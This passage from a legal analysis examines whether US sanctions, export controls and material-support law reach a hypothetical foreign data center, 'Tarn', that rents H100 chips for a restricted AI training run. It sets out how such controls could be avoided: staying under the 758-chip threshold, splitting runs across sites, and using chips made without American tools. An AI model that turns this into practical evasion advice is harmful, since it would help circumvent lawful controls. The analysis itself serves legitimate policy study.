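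If the developer's bank converts the money through dollars in New York, prosecutors would have an American transfer. But without evidence that Tarn's managers knew about the transfer, the reasoning in *Atilla* should protect them from conviction.

### If the developer pays in a dollar stablecoin

A dollar stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. The developer could send 2.88 million of them directly to Tarn's digital wallet without a correspondent bank, and a network of computers would record the transfer on a shared ledger. The token's dollar value wouldn't by itself create an American offense, since what matters in *Banki* and *Atilla* is the service that someone performs in the United States.

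Banki's hawala also moved value without sending money across the border, but it ended in an American bank account. A transfer between two foreign wallets may have no American at either end, so prosecutors would look for one elsewhere in the transaction. If an American company issued the tokens and Tarn later redeemed them, prosecutors could argue that the company had helped complete a payment from a sanctioned developer. Tarn would answer that the developer had finished paying when the tokens arrived, and that the issuer was serving only Tarn when it redeemed them. Neither *Banki* nor *Atilla* settles this question.

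Tarn could instead sell the tokens for local currency on a foreign exchange. American prosecutors would then have little basis for jurisdiction unless the exchange or the buyer was American. Tarn would risk prosecution if it knew that the exchange, like Binance, matched foreign sellers with American users.

Issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet, and an issuer that wants to keep doing business in the United States has good reason to cooperate with American officials. If the $2.88 million were in stablecoins, Tarn could lose it without anyone having to prove what its managers knew.

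## Whether a chip made with American technology stays under American law

If American export law still applies to the chips in Tarn's data center, prosecutors have a link to the United States that doesn't depend on how the customer pays. The chips also stay there for years, while a dollar payment passes through New York in seconds.

Congress gave officials power over foreigners mainly through items under American jurisdiction, which the export rules call "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR that defines their scope, an item outside the United States can qualify because of:

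- American origin. An item made in the United States remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes.
- American content. A foreign-made item is covered if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value.
- American technology. The foreign direct product rules (FDPR) cover some foreign-made items because American technology, software or equipment helped make them.

The EAR also covers anything physically in the United States, even in transit. A server shipped from Taiwan to Brazil is subject to the EAR while it is being transferred between planes in Anchorage, regardless of who made it.

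Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. In most cases, prosecutors would have to show that Tarn's chips were subject to the EAR and that Tarn did something with them that required a license it didn't have.

### American parts in a foreign server

The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if "controlled" American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran. Content is controlled if it would itself need a license to go to the same destination.

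Suppose a foreign company builds a server worth $200,000 with $30,000 of controlled American parts, so the American share is 15 percent. The EAR would cover the server if it were going to Iran but not if it were going to China. With $60,000 of such parts, the share would be 30 percent and the EAR would cover both shipments. If the parts needed no license for Germany, the American share of a shipment there would count as zero.

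BIS has removed the exemption for some products, including certain very fast computers that contain controlled American chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access removed it for covered American items when the person moving them knows they are for a prohibited data center use.

The calculation leaves out the technology and source code that engineers used to design or produce a foreign-made product. The H100, which Nvidia designed in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, may therefore have little or no American content, so BIS needs an FDPR to cover it.

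### The advanced-computing rule, step by step

BIS has several FDPRs. The one that Seagate and Bosch broke covers goods for certain listed companies, including Huawei. The most important for Tarn is the advanced-computing rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.9(h), which tests the product and then its destination. It applies to an H100 as follows:

1. The chip must be on BIS's list of advanced computing items, which also includes computers and other equipment containing such chips. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. An H100's TPP is 15,824.
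2. The chip must have one of two links to American technology. It may be the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, meaning that someone used the technology or software to produce it directly. The chip-design technology that Nvidia used in California provides this link. Alternatively, the chip may come from a factory that is itself a direct product of listed American technology, or that has a "major component" of that kind. TSMC's factories use American equipment for essential steps, so an H100 has this link as well.
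3. Someone must know that the chip is going to a place the rule covers. The rule now covers "any location worldwide", so this condition excludes nothing.

The rule's worldwide scope is fairly new. An older version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covered chips going to certain groups of countries, or to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. It did not cover an H100 made in Taiwan that a Japanese company bought for use in Japan. In January 2025, BIS made the scope worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips in nearly every country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, contains the new wording. BIS rescinded most of that plan in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100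 is now subject to the EAR in any country. This comes close to giving the chip a nationality, which the European Communities said in 1982 that goods could not have.

The license requirement is narrower. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Shipments to some American-headquartered buyers are exempt. Tarn's supplier needs a license to sell it more H100s if Tarn is in Malaysia, but being in Norway would not by itself require one.

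BIS tried to extend the method to AI models in the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an FDPR for the weights of certain models, the numbers that a model learns in training. This FDPR treated a foreign data center full of controlled chips as the "plant" and the model as its product. If Tarn's customer had trained a large enough model, the model could have been under American export law even if everyone involved was foreign. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the category of controlled model weights on which this FDPR depended.

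### Moving or handing over the chips

Once Tarn owns H100s, American law restricts reexports (shipping them to another foreign country) and in-country transfers (changing their user or use at home).

Tarn neither reexports its chips nor transfers them in-country by running the same machines for the same purpose in the same building. If it sends broken servers to a repair shop in Singapore, it has reexported them and may need a license. If it sells 500 chips to a local university, it has made an in-country transfer, which would generally require a license in Malaysia but not in Norway. If it hands the whole data center over to the local subsidiary of a Chinese developer, it needs a license in either country. It is harder to say whether renting the chips to a new customer changes their end user. BIS addressed that question for large data centers in section 744.24 of its November rule.

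Tarn can't defend itself by showing that its own country allowed the sale. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, complying with either foreign law or the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) doesn't excuse anyone from complying with the other.

Software gives American officials another way to control chips already abroad. Some machines and programs need a license key that the supplier renews from time to time. If exporting the machine would require an export license, supplying the key generally does too. This applies even if the machine needed no export license when it was shipped and BIS imposed the requirement later, for example by putting its owner on the Entity List. If Tarn's servers depend on such a key and BIS lists Tarn, the supplier can't lawfully renew it without permission. Some of Tarn's servers could then stop working when their keys expire.

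### Buyers with a Chinese parent

A company in Beijing could avoid rules based only on location by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia and buying its chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore required a license, from 17 November 2023, for sales to any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. An exporter has to trace ownership to the ultimate parent. A sale to a Malaysian buyer owned by a Singaporean holding company that belongs to a company in Beijing needs the same license as a sale to the Beijing company.

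The AI Diffusion Rule made the headquarters requirement harder to follow. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS had first placed the requirement among the controls on particular users, in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6, making it part of the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, which left sellers unsure whether the headquarters requirement was still in force.

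Some Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a South China Morning Post report in which one unnamed source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. That is weak evidence for so large a figure, but even a tenth of it would be far more chips than Tarn has.

On 31 May 2026 BIS said that the requirement had been in force all along and that its non-enforcement policy applied only to sales that had needed no license before the AI Diffusion Rule. On 17 June, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), it confirmed that the guidance also covers computers and other products containing the most powerful chips.

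BIS has the better legal argument. Tom's Hardware described the guidance as closing a loophole, which would mean the earlier purchases were legal, but Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* notes that the May 2025 announcement neither formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule nor changed any license requirement from before 2025. The law firm also describes confusion across the industry that it says could have led to inadvertent violations. A seller who misread the policy would have a good defense to a criminal charge but a much weaker one to a civil penalty.

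If BIS is right, sellers lacked a required license for many of the chips they have sold to Chinese-owned subsidiaries since November 2023. Later owners of those chips could also face legal trouble as a result.

### General Prohibition Ten

The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. The first nine are fairly specific, but the law firm GW Thompson Law describes the tenth as open-ended and expansive. It applies to anyone who knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with an item subject to the EAR. That person may not sell, buy, finance or transfer the item, or "store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" it.

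Suppose Tarn bought its 2,000 H100s second-hand from a broker, who had bought them from a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia that had received them without the required license. If Tarn doesn't know this, it has not broken General Prohibition Ten. A year later BIS sends Tarn a letter describing the original sale and listing the chips' serial numbers. Tarn now has good reason to believe a violation occurred, and the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The prohibition covers using, servicing and storing the chips, so it applies if Tarn keeps the machines running, replaces a faulty part, or even switches everything off and keeps the chips. The lawful course is to tell BIS and ask for permission to keep them.

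General Prohibition Ten is useful to a government trying to stop a training run because it doesn't depend on the customer. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the developer was training or that Tarn knew about it. It would be enough that the chips were smuggled and Tarn knew they were. But the prohibition is a poor fit for a ban on dangerous training, because it would apply equally to a provider that used smuggled chips to forecast the weather. It also can't be used against a provider whose chips were never involved in an export violation.

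The reprieve that BIS gave existing data centers in May 2026 covers storing, servicing and disposing of chips as well as using them, but only for "bona fide operators" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads this as a partial exception to General Prohibition Ten. The law firm notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operator" and that the term could cover several of the businesses involved in running one data center. It advises operators to recheck their obligations when they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services.

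This reprieve would give Tarn only limited protection. BIS did not mention selling the chips or moving them to another country. Its statement that operators need not stop "because of this guidance" suggests that the reprieve is for people who did not expect the headquarters requirement to apply to them, so it may not help a provider that knows its chips were smuggled with forged papers. BIS can also withdraw the reprieve at any time. In its November rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

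### Which breaches can be crimes

The Export Control Reform Act has no separate list of minor breaches that can only lead to a fine. Any violation of the EAR can be a crime if the defendant committed it willfully, with the same maximum penalties as under IEEPA. For Tarn's managers, the likely charges would be:

- shipping controlled chips to another country without a required license, or handing them to a new user at home without one;
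- using, servicing or selling chips they know someone exported illegally;
- lying to BIS, or hiding the real buyer, to get chips that would otherwise need a license;
- attempting any of these, conspiring with others to do them, or helping someone else do them.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned companies in May 2025 that merely using certain Chinese AI chips, including specific models in Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating American export controls. It listed imprisonment among the possible penalties.

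A person can know that chips were smuggled without acting willfully. A manager in Tarn's country might know that a broker had lied to an American exporter and still believe that American law did not apply to what he did with the chips at home. That belief could defeat a criminal charge if a jury found it honest. He could hardly maintain it after receiving a letter from BIS that explained General Prohibition Ten. If he understood the law and ignored it because he thought the United States had no right to make it, he acted willfully.

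Confusion over the headquarters requirement is a weak excuse for sales made after May 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks BIS may be preparing to enforce it more actively, because the guidance pointed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

### Chips made without American tools

The de minimis rule depends on percentages, but the advanced-computing FDPR doesn't. A single essential machine can bring a factory's entire output of advanced chips under American law. Assuming that a chip is powerful enough to be on BIS's list, the rule gives these results:

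| How companies designed and made the chip | Subject to the EAR under the FDPR? |
|---|---|
| Designed in California, made in Taiwan | Yes, through both the design technology and the factory |
| Designed in Europe without American technology, made in Taiwan | Yes, through the factory's American equipment |
| Designed in China with listed American software, made on machines with no American technology behind them | Yes, through the software |
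| Designed and made in China with no American software, equipment or technology | No |

A chipmaker can't escape the rule just by avoiding American machines, because a machine built in Japan or the Netherlands also counts if it is a direct product of listed American technology and is essential to production. BIS counts testing equipment too. A chipmaker could therefore replace most of these tools and remain fully covered. The rule would stop applying to its new chips once it had replaced all the tools and its designers had stopped using American software.

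A foreign direct product rule (FDPR) could cover a chip and still be hard to enforce in court, because prosecutors would have to prove that the chip depends on American technology. That is easy for an H100, because Nvidia is an American company and its records are in the United States. For a Huawei chip, prosecutors would have to show which software the designers used or which machines were in a Chinese factory, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government has any reason to help. The Bureau of Industry and Security offers a model certificate that suppliers can sign to tell buyers that an item could be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under an FDPR, but signing is voluntary and a Chinese chipmaker would gain nothing by it.

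Only a small share of the world's AI chips is likely to be outside the rule today. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, all in factories with American equipment, and some of the remaining tenth or so also come from factories that use American machines. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China, about 5.5 percent of the world total, but that figure counts chips by owner. A Chinese company may own Nvidia chips, which are covered, and many Chinese-made chips are probably covered too.

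A small share is only modestly reassuring, because a developer that wants to avoid American law can choose which chips it uses. The run at Tarn needs 2,000 chips as fast as an H100, less than 0.2 percent of the number that Epoch attributes to China. A single factory that could make competitive chips without American tools could supply many runs of this size.

### Tarn with each kind of chip

If Tarn bought its H100s from an authorized seller with any license it needed, Tarn may own and run them, but they are subject to the EAR. American law restricts moving them, selling them or putting them to a different use. Prosecutors have a case based on the chips themselves only if Tarn breaks one of those restrictions or if renting to the developer counts as a breach.

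If the developer is Chinese and arranged the purchase in Tarn's name, prosecutors have a better case. BIS applies the headquarters requirement to chips "for" companies with a parent in a D:5 country. If the developer paid for the chips, chose where to put them and had sole use of them from the first day, prosecutors could argue that Tarn was only the nominal buyer and that the seller had needed a license. If Tarn's managers hid the arrangement from the seller, they could be charged with causing an unlicensed export.

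If Tarn's chips were designed and made using nothing American, the FDPR doesn't apply to them, but the servers might still contain American parts. If each $200,000 server contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, Tarn could resell the servers in most countries without regard to the EAR, though not in Iran. BIS could still put Tarn on the Entity List, but that would not make its existing contract a crime.

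Huawei's Ascend chips would put Tarn in the most uncertain position. BIS has warned that using specific Ascend models may violate American law, but Huawei's salesman may assure Tarn that the chips were made without American technology. Tarn has no practical way to inspect the factory to check. If its managers read the warning and bought the chips anyway, prosecutors could use the warning as evidence of knowledge, but they would still have to prove a violation.

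## Whether renting out computing power counts as an export

Suppose Tarn's H100s are subject to American export law and a developer in Beijing rents 2,000 of them. The developer sends its data and programs over the internet, the chips run them in Tarn's building, and the finished model goes back to Beijing. The chips never cross a border, and Tarn still owns them. From January 2009 until November 2026, the official American position was that a firm renting out computing power this way was not exporting anything.

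### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In a letter to a company that had asked about cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that renting out computing power is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider that also sent its customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would be exporting those items, but the computing itself would still not be an export.

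BIS also said that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Nor were they the exporters of data that a customer produced on their machines, because the customer got the main benefit of sending it abroad. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, since the EAR defined an exporter as a person in the United States. On that reasoning, a foreign developer could have trained a model on rented chips in Virginia and downloaded it without anyone counting as the exporter, unless the provider was acting as the developer's agent.

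The letter set some limits, but they mattered mostly to Americans. An American cloud firm needed a license if it knew its service would directly help a missile program in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere. It might also need permission from the Treasury to serve some customers. The license requirement would not have applied to Tarn because it is not American.

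The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried putting conditions on the computer instead of the service. An exception called APP let exporters ship some fast computers abroad without an individual license, as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. The company said it could not comply, because cloud software sends each job to whichever machine is free. BIS agreed that the condition did not apply where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. That argument would be much weaker for AI training, since a developer that rents 2,000 accelerators for a month usually has them to itself, and Tarn knows which ones they are.

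In the second letter, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of the software, even when the users were foreign governments. It followed the 2009 letter without reconsidering whether computing power should be treated the same way.

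As a result, American export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a license, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could rent them from Tarn. BIS could still put Tarn on the Entity List for helping to train certain models with military uses, as it warned in 2025, but renting out the chips would not have been an export offense.

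Each opinion was a letter about facts that a particular company had described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. One of those facts was that the provider could not see what its customers were running. BIS could therefore have argued, without changing its rules, that the opinions did not cover a large AI contract. Prosecutors would have had trouble convicting anyone on that basis, because a provider that had relied on BIS's letters could say that it honestly thought it was obeying the law.

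### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It added section 744.24 to the EAR, which still controls chips and not the service of computing. A license is necessary when all of these conditions are met:

1. The item is an advanced chip, a computer containing such chips, or related software or technology, and it is subject to the EAR.
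2. Someone exports it, reexports it or transfers it in-country.
3. That person knows the item is for a data center that will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
4. The computing power comes to more than 12 million TPP.

The data center can be anywhere, including in a country to which companies can normally export chips without a license. The rule calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" chips, a new name from an executive order. The customer does not have to be trying to build a superintelligent system for the rule to apply.

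Someone who ships chips to a data center without knowing about its Chinese customer doesn't need a license under this section. But here, as elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that such a customer is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who indirectly owns or controls them. In 2009 it had told providers that they didn't even need to ask a customer's nationality.

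The word "indirectly" matters because cloud firms often rent to resellers. If Tarn rents its 2,000 chips to a Singaporean company that then rents them to the Beijing developer, Tarn's direct customer is Singaporean, but Tarn may still be providing computing power to a Chinese one.

Section 744.24 also removes the de minimis exemption, so the control still applies to American chips built into a foreign product. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

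The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS considers them less dangerous. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a general model, and a provider may not be able to see which its customer is doing. If the developer falsely tells Tarn that it runs an online shop, Tarn may have a defense, depending on what else Tarn knew.

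BIS will decide applications for licenses to rent out chips case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling them. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it presumes denial for exports to companies with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the end user is somewhere else. BIS would therefore presume denial if a Chinese company wanted to own H100s in Malaysia, but not if Tarn applied to rent the company the same chips. The difference makes some sense, because Tarn can cut off a customer that breaks the license conditions, but a seller cannot take a chip back.

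### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3 chips. Tarn can rent at most 758 H100s to Chinese-headquartered customers without crossing it.

| Rental to a developer with a Chinese parent | H100s | Total TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most that stays below it | 758 | 11,994,592 | No |
| One more chip | 759 | 12,010,416 | Yes |
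| Tarn's contract | 2,000 | 31,648,000 | Yes |
| The largest share if the developer splits the contract among three separate data centers | 667 | 10,554,608 | No |

Tarn's contract is about 2.6 times the threshold. The total includes only the computing power that Tarn provides to these customers, so a data center with 100,000 chips could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without a license under this section. If the chips were faster, it could rent out fewer without a license.

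A developer might avoid the threshold by splitting its work among data centers, so the rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If Tarn owns three such sites and rents out 667 chips at each, it has provided 2,001. It is harder to say whether the data centers are linked if they belong to three unrelated firms, because the developer would have to connect the sites itself to train one model on all of them. Each firm may be below the threshold and unaware of the other two.

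The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest. It says the threshold and how sites are added up are key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The threshold is also a poor match for a ban on large training runs. TPP measures how fast the chips work, while the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues limits the total number of operations. At the speed they assume, the 758 H100s that a Chinese developer may rent freely under section 744.24 would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, compared with six days for Tarn's 2,000. A developer willing to wait can therefore complete a run that the draft forbids without triggering the American rule.

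The license requirement in Section 744.24 also doesn't depend on how dangerous the run is. Tarn can rent a developer any number of chips for any model if the developer and its parent are in France, but it needs a license to provide 2,000 chips if they are in China, even for a weather forecast.

### If Tarn moves no chip

The rule is easiest to apply to new chips. A distributor that ships 1,000 H100s to Tarn, knowing the Beijing developer will use them, has made an unlicensed export. If Tarn deceived the distributor about the customer, Tarn caused the violation.

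Now suppose Tarn bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and rented them to local companies. Those contracts end in December 2026, and Tarn signs a new one with the Beijing developer. It doesn't ship or buy anything, or lie to anyone, to do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security nonetheless says that the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a license if a data center starts providing significant computing power to such a customer after the original export.

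Prosecutors could charge Tarn with an unlicensed in-country transfer, since a change of use can count as one even if the chips stay where they are. On BIS's theory, Tarn's chips had a permitted use when they served local companies and a restricted one once they began serving the developer. Morrison Foerster reads the rule the same way and adds that it applies even if the chips' holder had no part in the original sale, so buying them second-hand would not protect Tarn.

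Signing the contract probably does not complete the offense, because the chips' use changes only when the developer gets access to them. But the contract would be good evidence of what Tarn planned. If Tarn and the developer both knew that Tarn needed a license and agreed to go ahead without one, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy even before the developer used the chips.

Tarn's best defense is that nothing about the chips has changed. Tarn rented out computing power before it met the developer and still does, so only the customer is new. BIS reasoned in 2009 that a cloud customer receives no commodity, so Tarn could say that the developer never became the chips' user and that BIS cannot turn a service into a transfer just by calling it one.

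Prosecutors would answer that export law has long covered what a foreign owner does with an American item. If a factory buys a controlled machine tool to make car parts and then uses it to make missile parts, the tool's use has changed even though the tool has not moved. Section 744.24 gives owners advance notice of which change matters. This is a good argument, but the comparison is imperfect because the machine tool makes a different product, while Tarn's chips may do exactly the same arithmetic for the developer as for the previous customer. BIS has to persuade a court that "use" can depend on who benefits from the work.

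A court would probably accept that export controls cover renting out computing power in a clear case, such as when a provider replaces all its local customers with one Chinese laboratory. Congress gave the president broad power over in-country transfers by foreigners, and BIS has published the restriction. But the rule is only weeks old, and no court has ruled on the theory in a criminal case against a foreign cloud firm.

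Other cases would be harder to prosecute. Suppose Tarn rents 2,000 chips to a developer in Singapore, and a Beijing company then buys the developer. Tarn is now providing computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, although it has signed no new contract and changed nothing in its data center. Prosecutors could hardly say that Tarn did anything on the day of the purchase. But they could argue that Tarn knowingly put the chips to a restricted use if it continued the service after learning of the purchase.

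A customer can also come under the restriction by expanding. If the Beijing developer starts with 700 H100s, Tarn is at about 11.1 million TPP and needs no license under section 744.24. If the developer adds 100 more, the total rises to about 12.7 million and Tarn needs one. The offense would then be switching on the extra chips without a license, and the person who does so may be an engineer who has never read the contract. He could not be convicted if he didn't know the law forbade it, but a manager who approved the expansion after reading a warning from the supplier might be.

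The new rule has one practical advantage over a charge based on the payment, because it requires a license before the developer gets access, while a dollar payment may reach New York only after a six-day run is over. A provider that wants to obey American law must therefore turn the developer away or get a license from BIS first.

### Providers that already had Chinese customers

The hardest provision to explain as a transfer applies to data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold when the rule came out. To continue, they must get a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they "face future export restrictions".

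That phrase sounds more like a threat to withhold chips than a threat of prison. If Tarn signed the Beijing developer in 2025 and keeps serving it in March 2027, the chips still have the same owner and the same customer, and it is hard to identify any export, reexport or change of use. Prosecutors could point out that under the provision such a data center "must" obtain a license. Tarn could reply that the penalty for failing to do so, given in the same sentence, concerns future exports. A criminal statute should give clearer notice than this provision does.

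The threat may work well enough without prosecutions. A cloud firm has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive, and would have trouble replacing its American supply. Tarn could also unintentionally commit a new violation, for instance by ordering more H100s for the same customer.

These providers have more at risk because of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster disputes. If the old contracts were lawful, a provider only has to decide what to do before February. If some of them were already illegal, the provider may be holding unlawfully exported chips, and General Prohibition Ten would restrict what it can do with them now.

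BIS has some basis for saying that earlier law covered part of this business, because the headquarters requirement arguably already applied to chips that a provider bought for a Chinese developer's sole use. The argument is much weaker if the provider bought chips for its general business and a Chinese company later rented some of them. BIS had twice told companies that using remote computers was not an export, and Wiley Rein's account of the law before November 2026 is hard to reconcile with a general prohibition.

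A criminal case about the earlier contracts would be harder still. The US Constitution forbids punishing someone under a rule that didn't exist when they acted, so prosecutors would have to rely on the older rules. They would also have to show that the provider knew it was breaking those rules when the agency's published opinions suggested it wasn't.

### The government's reasons and the objections

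The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies wherever they are, and the government believes a company that may not buy the chips should not be able to get the same computing power by renting them. BIS lists several ways hostile states could use advanced AI, including to develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation.

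This argument is strong for training, because a developer that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model after the contract ends, and so gains nearly as much as if it had owned the chips. The argument is weaker for running a finished model, which the rule also covers, because the provider can cut off access at any time.

Even people who accept the rule's aim may object to how the government made it. BIS issued the rule but said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS also put the rule into force before asking for comments, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to *Commerce moves to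 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Neither fact is likely to get a defendant acquitted. But companies can usually point out unclear wording before they have to comply with it, and here they must comply while they comment. That matters most for a foreign cloud firm trying to determine whether two of its sites are linked or whether a customer's software counts as a recommender system.

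The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements for chips. Tarn's government could face these measures over Tarn's contract even if it thinks the United States has no right to regulate that contract. China objected to the rule the next day as a claim over trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. That objection is strongest against the part about changes of use, because the customer and the provider are both foreign, the work happens abroad, and the only American element is a chip that may have left its factory years ago.

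### What an act of Congress would add

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport and transfer. BIS could also issue licenses and impose penalties for remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

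The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, brought it up under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. In June the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), to pass the bill and a Senate companion, S. 3519, to close a "dangerous loophole".

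The defense bill may offer another route, since Congress passes one every year and often attaches other measures to it. As of 3 December 2026, lawmakers were weighing stricter chip controls for the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would help prosecutors mainly by simplifying the charge. Under section 744.24, the government has to show that Tarn transferred its chips by changing their use. If BIS could require a license for remote access itself, the government would only have to show that Tarn gave the developer access without a license. It would no longer have to argue that a chip can be transferred without moving, and there would be much less uncertainty about providers that already have Chinese customers.

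The act would also settle an argument about BIS's authority. Tarn's lawyers could now cite the House vote as a sign that Congress did not think existing law covered remote access, since otherwise it would not need a new act. American courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and BIS can answer that section 744.24 covers chip transfers, which Congress has already authorized it to regulate. But the vote would still help a defendant show that he honestly thought the law did not apply to him.

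The bill might also cover dangerous training better than the present rule does. It would allow controls on remote access if officials determine that a use of the item could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That test concerns what the customer does with the chips as well as where it is headquartered. BIS could perhaps use it to require a license for any foreign developer's training run above a certain size, including one by the French developer that section 744.24 does not cover. The new power would still not cover an American developer renting from Tarn, because the bill concerns access by foreign persons, but the United States can regulate its own citizens in other ways.

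The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access very broadly, covering access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A provider that carelessly failed to notice who was behind a reseller might therefore owe a civil penalty. Prosecutors would presumably still have to prove willfulness to convict its managers, since the bill extends the Export Control Reform Act's existing penalties, and the criminal ones require willfulness.

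An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a rule. In 2025, for example, BIS announced that it would not enforce a major rule issued four months earlier. But the bill would give BIS a power without requiring the agency to use it, so a later administration could decline to use it against foreign providers without asking Congress.

The bill would still cover only remote access to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". If Tarn's accelerators were made without American parts, technology or tools, Tarn could rent any number of them to the developer without breaking either the present rule or the proposed act.

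## Whether material-support law can reach a foreigner with no American tie

Unlike sanctions and export charges, Section 2339B, the ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, doesn't depend on a link to something American, such as a bank, a supplier or a chip. If Tarn's customer were such a group, Tarn's managers could be guilty under American law even if the group paid in local currency and the chips contained no American technology. Terrorist groups may be unlikely customers for 2,000 accelerators, so the statute matters here mainly as a model for a similar law that Congress could write against supplying computing power for forbidden AI training.

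### What the crime consists of

The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization, or to attempt or conspire to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.

The organization must be on a list that the Secretary of State keeps. Before adding a group, the Secretary must find that its terrorism threatens Americans or U.S. national security, which here includes foreign relations and economic interests.

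The provider must know either that the United States has designated the group or that the group engages or has engaged in terrorism. A manager at Tarn who knows that a customer bombs markets meets this requirement even if he has never heard of the American list and doesn't want the bombings to succeed. When Congress passed the law in 1996, it found that such groups were "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them commit crimes. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about people who wanted to teach designated groups to settle disputes peacefully.

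Material-support law requires knowledge about the customer, not knowledge of the law. This is easier to prove than the willfulness that sanctions and export crimes require, and a manager's honest belief that American law stops at the American border would not help him.

### Whether rented computing power is material support

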